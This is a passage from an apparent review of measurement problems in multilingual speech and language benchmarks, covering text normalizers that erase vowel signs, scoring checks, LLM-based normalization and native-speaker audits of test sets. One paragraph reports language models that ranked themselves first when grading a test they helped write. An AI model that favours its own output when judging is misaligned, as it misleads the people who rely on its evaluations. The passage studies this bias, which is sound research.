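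The rates also vary by field. They are 39% and 44% for two rankings of language models, 46% for speech recognition and 75% for one of the forecasting rankings. Oh's description of the result as "more than half" is therefore a little too strong for language technology.

The speech figures come from eight English datasets on the Open ASR Leaderboard. A system passes the second test if it wins on at least five of them, and the third if it still leads after any one dataset is removed. Both tests are much more lenient than an ordinary significance test, which found a reliable difference in only 9% of the pairs, though with eight datasets such a test can detect only very consistent differences.

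The same tests work on languages. Suppose two speech recognizers have these word error rates, in percent:

| Language | System A | System B | Gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | −1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| 5 | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Average | 22.4 | 23.6 | +1.2 |

A researcher could claim the state of the art in multilingual speech recognition for system A because it wins on average, yet speakers of four of the five languages would be better off with system B. A passes the first test, with an effect size of 1.2 divided by 4.9, or 0.24. It fails the second because its win rate is 20%. It also fails the third because removing language 5 puts B ahead, so A's breakdown point is one in five, or exactly 20%. A researcher who reported only the effect size would have missed both failures.

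A good result in language 5 might still deserve more weight, because its speakers have the worst service and ten points could matter more to them than one point does to speakers of the other languages. But neither system is usable at a 60% error rate, so A gets credit in the average for making fewer errors in a language where both fail.

The example also shows how the choice of normalizer can determine a multilingual ranking. Scoring is often least reliable in the languages with the highest error rates. In the Hindi results of Mudi and colleagues, the gap between two models moved by 6.4 points when the normalizer changed from Whisper's to one that keeps the vowel signs. If A's lead in language 5 shrank by as much, from 10 points to 3.6, B would be ahead on average.

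### Which explanations have evidence?

Four things could explain why flawed scores spread and last: shared code, the need to compare with earlier figures, reviewers who cannot read the language, and rewards for first place. More than one of these explanations could be true, but the evidence for them differs a lot.

The evidence for shared code is direct. According to its header, most of the leaderboard's file comes from Whisper, and the same function with the same wrong comment appears in copy after copy. Kacprzak and Fraś add that few proven public tools normalize numbers in languages other than English, so a team that rejects the usual code often has to write its own. Sound practice also spreads through shared code. Researchers had known for years about the problem sacreBLEU solves, and they adopted it once there was a program that was easy to run.

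Shared code helps explain how the fault spread, but it is a weaker explanation of why the fault lasted, since Hugging Face evidently edits its copy. A printed warning isn't enough to stop people using flawed scores. Since October 2017, a widely used older BLEU script has displayed a notice that its scores depend on the user's tokenizer and are unlikely to be consistent between research groups. Marie, Fujita and Rubino found that researchers kept reporting its scores and comparing them with those in other papers.

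The rise in copied scores in translation research is good evidence that many authors want a number they can compare with earlier ones. However, the survey only assumes that this is why they keep using BLEU, since it didn't ask anybody. It does give one example of pressure from reviewers. In a public collection of reviews from 2017, a reviewer was "rather suspicious" because a paper gave METEOR scores and no BLEU.

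In speech recognition, researchers who replace the common normalization script with their own rules get scores that can't be compared directly with other published results. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) scores Hindi with an existing benchmark's normalizer and extends the same steps to Telugu and Odia. The tables of number words for those two languages were generated by rule, and no native speaker had reviewed them, so the paper cautions against comparing its Telugu and Odia error rates with outside figures. Rahman also used separate rules for each group of languages. Both choices are better than deleting vowels, despite the loss of comparability.

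There is only indirect evidence that reviewers miss such faults because they cannot read the language. All three warnings came from people who were working on Malayalam or Tamil, and the repairs to the leaderboard's code were for English, which its maintainers and most of its users read. But a reviewer could have caught the fault without reading Tamil, because the rule was in the appendix and they only needed to know that Unicode's category for marks includes vowel signs. Nobody appears to have studied what reviewers asked about papers on Indian languages, but such a study could start with public collections of reviews.

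On rewards, Oh documents how common claims of state-of-the-art results are and argues that authors who hedge are at a disadvantage. That argument is opinion, since Oh has no data on whether reviewers accept bolder papers more often. The count is also rough. Oh searched abstracts for phrases such as "state-of-the-art", which includes papers that only compare themselves with state-of-the-art systems and misses those that claim the best result in other words. At ACL, the leading conference on language technology, the share of papers with such phrases fell from 33% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. If the rewards for first place were driving researchers to claim it, these claims should not have become rarer there, unless authors have just changed their wording.

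Competition can also expose a fault. Deepgram's team investigated how Whisper's Tamil score could be so good because the company had a rival product to sell. The incentive to check is weaker when a fault improves everyone's scores, as the cleaning code does. A company that stopped using the code would look worse than its rivals, and it loses nothing by keeping it until someone who reads Tamil looks closely.

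Shared code and comparability explain most of what happened, and measurements support both explanations. The flaw probably remains unfixed because the affected languages are not on the leaderboard, although this is an inference from the code, and the maintainers may have other reasons.

### Does a shared flawed script at least keep comparisons fair?

Researchers can defend a shared scoring script while accepting that it has faults. They argue that if everyone's score is wrong in the same way, the differences between scores are still meaningful, and that it would be worse if each team used its own normalizer. Post's case for sacreBLEU rests on a similar idea, which often holds within one language. Removing punctuation for all systems may be crude, but it rarely favours one of them by much.

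The argument fails when the fault affects the things being compared by different amounts, as it does between languages. These are the five languages with the lowest error rates in the 2022 blog post, ranked from best to worst:

| Language | Rank in OpenAI's figures | Rank with marks kept | Change in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 | 1 | +7.5 |
| Tamil | 2 | 4 | +31.8 |
| Hindi | 3 | 5 | +31.3 |
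| Urdu | 4 | 2 | +13.6 |
| Persian | 5 | 3 | +7.0 |

By OpenAI's figures, Whisper was 14 points better in Hindi than in Persian, but when the marks its normalizer deletes were kept, it was 10 points worse. Other differences between the two runs seem too small to explain the 24-point swing. Comparing Urdu with Hindi is the most informative because the spoken languages are so close. The normalizer had less to delete in Urdu, so Whisper looked slightly worse at Urdu than at Hindi when it was probably better.

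People make such comparisons, but they can be unreliable even between languages that share a script. A foundation that used the 2022 figures to decide which new recordings to fund would have prioritized Persian and Urdu over Hindi and Tamil. A developer who used them to aim for an acceptable error rate in every language would have stopped work on Hindi too early.

The argument can also fail within a language if two systems make different kinds of errors. Suppose one Hindi recognizer gets a consonant wrong in 5% of words and another gets a vowel sign wrong in 15%. The shared scoring script ignores vowel signs, so it gives the second system a perfect score for every team that runs it. A developer who fixed the vowel errors would see no gain and might drop the change.

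Two teams that rely on "Whisper normalization" may not be using the same script. Whisper's own code has two normalization functions, and Hugging Face's file has a class with a different default, so the teams' figures can be both wrong and inconsistent with each other.

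## How can a scoring method be checked before its numbers are used?

Researchers could have found most of the faults described so far without new recordings, using only the reference transcripts, the system's output and the cleaning code.

### Word counts and collisions

The quickest check is to count the words in the references before and after normalization. If the total rises sharply, the normalizer is splitting words into pieces. This check would have revealed the problem with Whisper's normalizer on a Tamil test set, since it split one 15-word Tamil sentence into 64 pieces.

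A count can also reveal small faults. Asadpour encountered one while scoring speech recognition on Garrusi Kurdish. The scoring code used a table to convert the references to plain Latin letters and replaced any character missing from the table with a space. An early version of the table lacked ü, which occurs 179 times in the transcripts. In 170 of those cases the letter was inside a word, so the space split the word in two, and the reference grew from 9,763 words to 9,933.

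The mistake still affects some figures in the published study. It scores Meta's MMS on 1,722 recordings with 9,763 reference words, and a second system on 1,703 of the same recordings with 9,912 words. The smaller set can't contain more words, because all of its recordings are also in the larger one. The second system's figures come from the old table, and Asadpour says they need recomputing. Readers can make this check whenever a paper prints its counts of substitutions, deletions and correct words, because these always add up to the number of reference words.

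The total can also change for good reasons, such as when a normalizer turns "nineteen eighty-four" into "1984". It stays the same if a normalizer deletes accents without leaving spaces, even when this loses meaning.

To find distinctions that a normalizer erases, a researcher can run it over every distinct word in the references, group the words by output, and print the groups with more than one word. Someone who reads the language then decides which groups contain spelling variants and which contain different words. In Hindi, one group would contain the words for "of", "to" and "that". *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026), a benchmark of African speech that mixes languages, gives examples from Nigeria. Without its accents and dots, the Yoruba *igba* can mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg", and *oko* can mean "farm", "husband", "vehicle" or "spear". The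 Igbo *akwa* can mean "cry", "bed", "cloth" or "egg".

Ashungafac and colleagues therefore kept the marks when scoring. Their code also computes the score without marks, but they don't publish that score. The gap between the two scores would show how many of each system's errors lie in the marks alone.

The collisions in a list should be weighted by word frequency. Two rare words that become identical will hardly change a score, but the Hindi words that collide are among the most frequent in the language. The list also does not show the opposite fault, in which a normalizer fails to merge two accepted spellings of one word.

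### Scores side by side

Researchers can report three error rates for the same output: on the raw text, after removing only punctuation and capitalization, and after full normalization. Comparing them shows how much each step changes the score but not whether the change is fair, so if full normalization lowers the rate a lot, the researchers need to explain why. The drop may be justified, as with the lists of accepted spellings behind OIWER, or it may come from the normalizer deleting vowels.

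They can also show that a ranking depends on the cleaning. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) reports error rates for speech recorded in cockpits under several normalizers:

| Normalization | Whisper turbo, WER (%) | Whisper large, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.20 | 68.49 |
| Numbers only | 62.18 | 59.76 |
| Whisper's basic normalizer | 49.49 | 52.23 |
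| Whisper's English normalizer | 48.88 | 52.08 |

The large model leads by 1.7 points on raw text but trails by 2.7 after basic cleaning. The additional English rules change very little. A reader who sees all four rows can therefore tell that the ranking depends on punctuation, capitals and similar matters, and can decide whether those should count.

The form of the reference can have the same effect. The European Parliament test set has transcripts with numbers written as words and as digits, and Kacprzak and Fraś scored against both. Before number normalization, prompting Whisper to write Polish numbers as words gave it the small lead described earlier when scored against the transcripts with words, but the prompted version was 0.9 points behind when scored against those with digits.

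Kuhn and Zimmermann compared scoring tools on one set of outputs in 52 languages. The average WER was 43.4% with JiWER, a popular scoring library, 39.6% with Whisper's normalizer and 35.7% with their own tool, OpenWER. JiWER and OpenWER gave practically the same result without normalization and OpenWER's joining of neighbouring words, so those two features together explain the 7.7-point difference.

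### Character error rate beside word error rate

*Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* compares character error rate (CER) and word error rate (WER) with human judgement. In each of three languages, 20 people rated four systems' transcripts of 50 sentences. The ranking by CER matched the human ranking slightly better than the ranking by WER in every language, with correlations of 0.75 against 0.70 in English, 0.51 against 0.47 in Malayalam and 0.46 against 0.41 in Arabic.

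Applying Whisper's English normalizer lowered the correlation between English scores and human ratings to 0.51 for CER and 0.36 for WER. The raters saw the punctuation and capitals that the normalizer removes, and probably cared about them, so a normalized score isn't necessarily closer to readers' judgments.

CER is most useful alongside WER, because a high WER with a low CER points to differences in spelling or word division. If a system writes the Māori word *rorohiko* ("computer") as two words in a five-word sentence, the WER is 40% and the CER 4.2%. CER can also distinguish between systems when their WERs are too close to 100% to do so. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, tested two set-ups on Uneme, an endangered language of Nigeria. The set-ups had WERs of 99.7% and 100%, but CERs of 46.1% and 62.7%.

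Character error rate (CER) doesn't show which characters a system gets wrong. For Yoruba, Chen and colleagues report a CER of 30.5%, along with error rates of 37.2% for tones and 15.1% for the features of the sounds, so the system was much worse at tone than at consonants and vowels. CER also counts differences of script as errors. The same Chinese sentence in simplified and traditional characters can have a CER of 37.5%.

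### A fixed reference for Garrusi Kurdish

When researchers compare scores side by side, they usually normalize both the references and the system's output, so each step changes the number of reference words as well as the number of errors, and the change in word error rate (WER) reflects both. Asadpour avoided this problem by simplifying the references once, which fixed their length at 9,763 words, and then converting only the system's output.

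The test used just under two hours of speech from five Garrusi speakers answering questionnaires. The recognizer was MMS, set to Central Kurdish and not trained on Garrusi. Asadpour scored its Arabic-script output three times: unchanged, after a program had converted it to the Latin letters of the references, and after the converted text had also been "folded". Folding removes accents and the signs for certain throat sounds so that the spelling matches the simplified references.

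| Output | WER (%) | CER (%) | Correct words | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 111.70 | 100.92 | 0 | 8,054 | 1,709 | 1,142 |
| Converted to Latin | 102.36 | 57.89 | 949 | 7,065 | 1,749 | 1,179 |
| Converted and folded | 97.85 | 51.20 | 1,419 | 6,487 | 1,857 | 1,209 |

In every row the correct, substituted and deleted words add up to 9,763, so the reference length is constant and the falling WER reflects closer agreement. Conversion lowered CER by 43 points but WER by only 9, because it made many letters match but few whole words. Any two texts in the same alphabet share some letters by chance, so the CER makes the system look slightly better than it is. Deletions and insertions rose slightly, so the whole gain came from substitutions that became matches.

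Asadpour points out that the first row is only a baseline for the comparison, not a recognition rate. Even the count in the last row may be too high or too low. Folding makes some different words identical, so some of the 1,419 matches may be wrong words. But 613 characters of the output were not in the conversion table, and each became a space, which could split a word that the system had recognized correctly. Most of them were placeholder symbols that software inserts for characters it can't process, and 74 were Arabic letters that the program had left unchanged.

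More seriously, Asadpour never ran a correct transcript through the same steps. If a perfect Arabic-script transcript came out with a WER of 30%, no recognizer could be expected to score much below that. The WER of a perfect transcript may well be high, because Arabic-script Kurdish leaves one short vowel unwritten, and in an earlier evaluation the conversion program detected it with only 39% accuracy. Asadpour considers this control necessary for any stronger reading of the results. It would require a Kurdish writer and a sample of the existing sentences. Kacprzak and Fraś ran an equivalent check for Polish. They checked that two correct transcripts, one with numbers written as digits and one with numbers written as words, became identical after normalization.

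The missing control matters even more when comparing systems. The second system in the study, which its developers had trained on Southern Kurdish, matched 26.9% of the reference words, against 14.5% for MMS. Its WER was still 109.56% because it wrote much more text. However, 12,330 characters of its output fell outside the table, twenty times as many as for MMS. The conversion program was written for Central Kurdish, so an unknown share of the second system's errors comes from the scoring.

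### A test for normalizers

ETC-Bench, which Qian and colleagues published in October 2026, tests the normalizer itself, using only text, on 1,098 pairs of sentences in 12 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one detail that a listener couldn't hear, such as "2 eggs" and "two eggs", the names Sara and Sarah, or the German spellings *Öl* and *Oel*. A good normalizer should turn both into the same text without damaging the rest of the sentence.

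A pair earns credit only if it meets two conditions:

1. The normalizer, working on each sentence separately, produces exactly the same text for both.
2. Neither sentence loses much meaning. A program rates how similar the two original sentences are to each other, then how similar each one is to its normalized version. The lower of those last two ratings may be at most 0.10 below the first.

The score is the percentage of pairs that meet both conditions. Suppose the two original sentences have a similarity of 0.97, and their normalized versions are 0.95 and 0.80 similar to the originals. The lower value, 0.80, is more than 0.10 below 0.97, so the pair fails even if the normalized texts are identical. The comparison uses the original pair's similarity because sentences that sound the same can differ in written meaning, as with the Mandarin words for "he" and "she".

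Whisper's normalizer scored 40.9 in English and 0 in Hindi and Bengali. It made 81 pairs identical in those two languages by removing script marks, but all of them failed the meaning condition. It also scored 0 in German, where it leaves pairs like *Öl* and *Oel* different. A zero can mean that a normalizer does too little or that it destroys too much, and a developer needs the results for each condition to know which.

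All 81 merges were rejected at the tolerance of 0.10, which Qian and colleagues fixed before the experiments. At 0.15, 25 of them (30.9%) would have earned credit, and Whisper's score in the two languages would have risen from zero to more than 10. The setting made almost no difference to harmless merges. In one run with a language model, 99.8% of the merged pairs passed at every tolerance from 0.08 to 0.12. The choice of tolerance therefore matters most for the damaging merges the condition is meant to catch, so a list of colliding words is still useful alongside the score.

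ETC-Bench also doesn't say how much a normalizer will distort a real error rate, because it gives rare and common phenomena similar weight.

### Normalization by language models

Writing rules for every language is slow, so some researchers now ask a language model to do the cleaning. Qian and colleagues tried three models, each with and without written rules that describe every kind of variation and the form to choose. For example, quantities should be written in digits, and German words should be spelled with *ä* instead of *ae*.

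| Model | Without written rules | With written rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 3.5 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 13.9 | 68.8 |

Without rules, the models did about as badly as the older rule-based programs, which averaged between 3.7 and 9.4. This is largely because the model sees each sentence in a separate session, so it has to choose the same form twice without access to its earlier choice. Recognizing that "2" and "two" are equivalent doesn't help without a rule for which one to write.

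The rules probably helped more on this test than they would on ordinary transcripts, because the researchers built the test from the same list of phenomena that the rules cover. However, the rules contain none of the test sentences. GPT-5.6-Sol, a sister model of GPT-5.6-Terra, drafted the sentence pairs before native speakers reviewed them. This could have helped GPT-5.6-Terra, but that model ranked last of the three when given the rules. Even the best model failed on nearly a third of the pairs.

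Another solution is to show the model the reference. Li and Ray (2026), in *mu-bench*, collected 4,270 utterances from phone calls to an AI banking agent in English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin. A language model rewrites each system's transcript in the style of the reference, and then a second step looks for serious errors. One native speaker per language also rated a sample, 1,847 transcripts in all. The table shows how well the automatic verdicts agreed with those ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement:

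| Cleaning before scoring | Any remaining word difference counts as an error | A language model judges whether the error is serious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Whisper's normalizer | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Language model that doesn't see the reference | – | 0.65 |
| Language model that sees the reference | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Cleaning with the model that worked without the reference gave worse results than no cleaning. For example, the model could turn "52" in a Spanish reference into *cinco dos* ("five two") and leave *cincuenta y dos* ("fifty-two") in the output, creating a new mismatch. Showing the model the reference solves this, but can lead it to correct real mistakes. It rewrote 12 of the 263 serious errors (4.6%) to match the reference. Li and Ray found that this changed no system's error rate by more than 0.6 points and did not change the ranking. The last column also shows that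 cleaning adds little when the judge is good, since the gap between 0.76 and 0.78 is within the margin of error. The cleaning is useful for people who want a usable WER.

A language model may also give different answers to the same question. In Li and Ray's test, the normalizer's output changed between runs on 1.1% of transcripts, but this changed no verdicts. Parulekar and Jyothi, whose LASER score for Indian languages also relies on a language model, saw small variations between runs. These were larger in languages with less training text, where rules are scarcest and a language model is most tempting. Parulekar and Jyothi suggest using a smaller model with fixed weights. Theirs classified 94 of 106 Hindi word pairs correctly, but only 6 of the 9 minor errors.

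A model used for scoring may also favour its own output. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test and score all three models on it. Each model ranked itself first on average. The bias was strong in translation from Bemba, a language of Zambia, but absent for Gemini in translation from Kurdish, probably because Gemini had more Kurdish training text. The bias shrank but didn't disappear when an independent metric did the scoring, so the models seem to have gained an advantage from writing the test sentences too.

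This was a study of translation, so it doesn't measure how much a normalizer would bias scores toward related models. Li and Ray used an OpenAI model to clean and judge transcripts from six companies, and OpenAI's system still came near the bottom. That is reassuring, but the only alternatives they tried in that role were other OpenAI models. Repeating the ranking with a normalizer from another company would be a better test. Ashungafac and colleagues switched off their optional correction by a language model because the model handles some African languages better than others, which would have affected the scores.

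### What a paper should state

Asadpour proposes that every paper state how it cut up the recordings, what the test set contains and in what written form it scored the text, and that it release the reference. The other studies supply reasons to add to this list:

- The normalizer, with its version and settings, and the order of the steps. The choice of tool moved the average over 52 languages by up to 7.7 points. A short code like sacreBLEU's signature would be enough if the software printed one.
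- The script of the references and of the raw output. Rahman measures whether a system wrote in the right script before any normalization, because normalization can change the characters and make the result look better.
- The segmentation. In the Garrusi test, 28.7% of the recordings have three words or fewer, so a single error there costs at least 33 points. This matters most if a paper averages the error rates of individual recordings and doesn't pool the errors.
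- The method of averaging. With basic cleaning, JiWER's average in the 52-language comparison was 29.9% over all transcripts and 43.4% over languages, apparently because languages with small test sets had much higher error rates.
- The make-up of the test set. Asadpour describes a Southern Kurdish benchmark with 773 recordings, which sounds like plenty, but they are 100 sentences read by eight people. Four of its five local varieties have one speaker each.
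- The treatment of empty outputs and failed recordings. Asadpour kept 75 empty transcripts in the main test but excluded 410 from a larger run. The effect was about a quarter of a point, small here but enough to reorder the leaders of an English ranking.
- The error counts, the references and the system's output for every recording.

The last item makes up for gaps in the others. The recordings and model for that Southern Kurdish benchmark are public, but the text-cleaning method is not. The system has a WER of 24.26% and a CER of 4.09%, and Asadpour points out that nobody can tell how much of the WER would remain if normalization accepted all the attested spellings. Ashungafac and colleagues describe their general rules step by step, but the additional rules that linguists wrote for each of 12 languages are not public, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores.

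The Open ASR Leaderboard asks anyone who submits a system to supply the evaluation scripts, and Srivastav and colleagues run them before publishing a score. This confirms that the score is reproducible, but rerunning the scripts also reproduces any error in the normalizer. If the raw output is published, anyone can rescore it with a different normalizer in minutes, without the model or the hardware to run it. Rahman has released raw output files. Asadpour plans to do the same and to publish a digital fingerprint of the reference file, so that others can confirm they are scoring against the same 9,763 words.

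## What do audits and native-speaker reviews find, and what do they cost?

Anyone can rescore a system from its published outputs, but rescoring won't reveal that a question is missing half its text or has a wrong answer key. Finding such errors requires reading the items. An audit does this systematically, usually on a sample, and a native-speaker review has native speakers do the reading.

### How an audit works

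*Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) describes the fairly typical review procedure used for the first 101 languages in FLORES. Evaluators for each language read 20% of the translated sentences, looked for mistakes in grammar, punctuation, spelling and meaning, and graded each mistake as minor, major or critical. The translations needed a score of 90 out of 100 to be included.

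The size of the sample limits what an audit can find. If 1% of a test's items are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. More common faults usually appear in a sample that size, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. When 90 of 100 sampled sentences are correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to identify a very bad test, but not to confirm that a decent one meets a 90% standard.

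The verdict also depends on the reviewer, so careful audits have two people read the same items. Their raw agreement can be misleading because most items are sound. If each reviewer flags 10% of the items at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

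If these two reviewers agree on 90% of the items, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which researchers usually call moderate. Many audits of small languages have only one reviewer per item, so κ can't be calculated.

### A hundred lines from each of 205 collections

In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues showed how to audit many languages with little labour. They examined training data rather than benchmarks, using five large public collections of web text from which developers build translation systems and language models. They drew up to 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language parts, and one person labelled each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language, or not language at all. The 51 volunteers together knew about 70 languages well. They were told to forgive small mistakes, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality.

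| Collection | Languages audited | Correct lines, average over languages (%) | Correct lines, weighted by size (%) | Languages with under half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (translation pairs) | 65 | 29 | 54 | 44 |
| ParaCrawl (translation pairs) | 21 | 76 | 83 | 4 |
| WikiMatrix (translation pairs) | 20 | 24 | 51 | 19 |
| OSCAR (single language) | 51 | 87 | 99 | 11 |
| mC4 (single language) | 48 | 72 | 93 | 9 |

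In 87 of the 205 parts, fewer than half the lines were usable, and 15 parts had no correct lines at all. Much of the Shona text in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian was Twi, a language from Ghana. The two averages in the table help explain why nobody had reported these problems. The eight largest languages make up 63% of the lines in mC4, and the text in those languages is nearly perfect.

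Kreutzer and colleagues also tested how well people can judge a language they don't know. Non-speakers relabelled some of the lines using dictionaries and web searches, and the team compared their labels with those of proficient speakers. In OSCAR, where the main question is whether a line is in the right language, the labels matched 98% of the time. For ten languages in CCAligned, the two groups agreed 79% of the time on whether a line was acceptable, with agreement ranging from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara.

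The team calls this strong evidence that good labels don't require proficiency, which seems too generous for translations. In the average CCAligned language, only 29% of lines were acceptable, so a rater who rejected every line without reading it would have been right 71% of the time, though the ten languages may have had a different mix. Agreement was also much lower when raters chose among all six detailed labels. The paper reports 66%, but the ten languages in its table average only 54%.

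People who don't speak a language can still spot junk text, which is common in web data. Benchmarks contain less junk and more flawed sentences that look fine to anyone who can't read the language.

### Correcting FLORES in African languages

*Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) reports errors in FLORES, which Kreutzer and colleagues used as a trusted measure of translation quality. In an early check, one native speaker, a linguist, reviewed a random 57% of the Yoruba text and found misspellings, words spelled in several ways and wrong tone marks.

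Abdulmumin and colleagues reviewed and corrected the FLORES translations in four languages. Their volunteers, who were students and researchers in computing and linguistics, compared each translation in their native language with the English. They covered both the development set, used for tuning, and the test set, used for final scores.

| Language | Sentences corrected, development set (of 997) | Sentences corrected, test set (of 1,012) |
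|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63%) | 70 (7%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (7%) | 62 (6%) |
| Tsonga | not reviewed | 83 (8%) |
| Zulu | 190 (19%) | 226 (22%) |

The Hausa version translated the name of the organization Planned Parenthood literally, as a phrase about planned parents, and the Zulu version did the same with Whitehall, the London street. A Northern Sotho sentence about a baby called Nadia, who was born by Caesarean section, implied that she had undergone the operation herself.

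The Hausa reviewers also suspected that much of the text was machine-translated, because several of its wrong word choices matched those of Google Translate. If they are right, Google's system was scored as correct for repeating its own mistakes, and its Hausa score is too high.

The gap between the two Hausa figures is odd, since the same organization produced both sets. The reviewers corrected nine times as many sentences in the development set but changed each one less. About a quarter of the distinct words differed between the old and new versions there, compared with half in the test set. Perhaps the reviewers fixed every small slip in the development set, such as a plain "d" for the Hausa letter ɗ, and only serious mistakes in the test set. The number of corrections depends on how strict the reviewers are as well as on the quality of the text. The paper doesn't explain the gap or say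 how many people read each sentence.

Nobody seems to have measured how much these corrections changed the scores of translation systems. Abdulmumin and colleagues take their BLEU and COMET figures as a sign of significant improvement, but these figures compare the old reference with the new one, so they only show how much the text changed.

The number of corrections gives some idea of how much scores are likely to change. Reviewers made 409 word edits in the Northern Sotho test set, about one for every 75 words, so no system's score can have moved much. In the Hausa development set they changed about one word in eight, which could matter. When a team did rescore systems on corrected Tamazight, as described earlier, the average score moved by less than a quarter of a point.

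### Which speakers?

Reviewers correct a text towards the variety of the language they write themselves, and the choice of variety can change scores substantially. South Africans and Mozambicans speak closely related varieties of Tsonga that share one language code, and FLORES+ had only the South African one. Ali, Mateus and Mangue (2026), in *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*, added the Mozambican variety, Xichangana, and scored the same system outputs against each reference. The BLEU score of Meta's NLLB-200 fell from 18.9 with the South African reference to 5.8 with the Mozambican one, and that of Google Translate fell from 22.4 to 7.1.

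Some of the difference is spelling. South Africans write *swa* and *leswaku*, while Mozambicans write *sva* and *lesvaku*. The letters "sv" occur 3,681 times in the new reference and 5 times in the old one.

Ali and colleagues attribute the whole fall to the variety, but even a second South African translation would have lowered the scores somewhat, because translators word sentences differently. Better evidence comes from a version of NLLB-200 that they trained on text from both varieties. It scored 12.9 on Xichangana, more than double the original model's score, while its South African score fell from 18.9 to 17.5. Readers of the two varieties evidently want different output, and South African volunteers could have perfected the old reference without helping a reader in Maputo.

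Disagreements within one language variety are harder to settle with a single reviewer. Taguchi and colleagues had one reviewer per language, so the reviewer's preference about South Azerbaijani spelling counted as an error.

### Faults that were there before translation

Bad multilingual tests have causes other than translation, which gets most of the blame. Nvidia and AI4Bharat audited two tests for Indian languages in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). MILU tests knowledge with questions from Indian examinations. IndicIFEval uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions, such as using a certain word.

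| Test | What was wrong | Items repaired | Items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | Part of the question is missing | 37 | 2,234 |
| MILU | Faulty translation | 482 | 525 |
| MILU | Refers to a chart or text that isn't there | 0 | 480 |
| MILU | Badly formed question | 232 | 172 |
| MILU | Same answer option appears twice | 0 | 156 |
| IndicIFEval | Instruction that the program never checked | 2,171 | 0 |
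| IndicIFEval | Failure to find word boundaries | 531 | 0 |
| IndicIFEval | Letters replaced before checking | 379 | 0 |
| IndicIFEval | Program checks something the prompt didn't ask | 107 | 0 |

Only 1,007 of the 4,318 faulty MILU items had a translation defect. Others referred to a missing chart, or had options such as "statements 1 and 3" without the statements. These items can only be answered by guessing. After the clean-up, three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher, and the gains were larger in languages with more faulty items.

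Like the fault in Whisper's normalizer, the faults in IndicIFEval come from code that assumes English letters. One routine for counting a letter's occurrences replaced any letter outside the basic Latin alphabet with a random Latin one, so a model told to use क five times would be marked on its use of, say, "q". The word-boundary failures probably have the same cause as Whisper's split words. Python's standard whole-word search can't find की, because it treats the final vowel sign as outside the word.

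Some of these errors raise scores and others lower them. Every answer presumably passes when an instruction isn't checked, while a correct answer fails when the search can't find a Hindi word in it.

The part of IndicIFEval that native speakers wrote contained substantially more flagged items than the translated part. Professionally translated questions can have defects too. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a human audit that found most of its defects in questions professionals had translated for OpenAI's multilingual MMLU. These defects were mainly wrong or corrupted answer options.

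### Tests that speakers write from the start

*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, is the largest attempt to avoid translation altogether. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries wrote the questions in their own languages. The test has 100 questions for each of 136 language varieties, and each question has one right and one wrong solution. About 60% of the questions involve local food, customs or similar knowledge.

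The organizers offered contributors co-authorship of the paper instead of payment, reasoning that researchers who speak a language care more about quality than paid annotators do. Most groups wrote everything by hand. Sixteen used a language model to draft questions first, and the two that kept count discarded 78% and 85% of the drafts. A final check by native speakers still led to changes in 7.3% of the questions.

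Scores are harder to compare across languages when the questions are written separately in each one. If a model scores 72% in Lingala and 90% in French, the Lingala questions may be harder, and the organizers say that difficulty varies a lot. They therefore added 103 questions that they wrote in English and had translated into 131 varieties, which led to the usual translation problems. They had to drop a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use one verb for both. They also dropped two more questions from the version in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, because it has no terms for north, south, east and west.

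The two parts allow a comparison within one language. The best result in Lingala was 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the native ones. Guessing narrows this gap, because the translated questions have four options and the native ones only two. After a standard correction for guessing, the scores are about 89% and 44%. The gap could mean that models are better at the Lingala language than at questions about life in the Congo, as the organizers suggest, or that the Lingala group wrote hard questions. The 72% score also has a margin of error of about nine points either way, because it is based on 100 questions.

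According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 experts wrote and reviewed 2,278 questions on Indian culture in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They also wrote the criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. OpenAI warns against comparing scores between languages, because each language has different questions.

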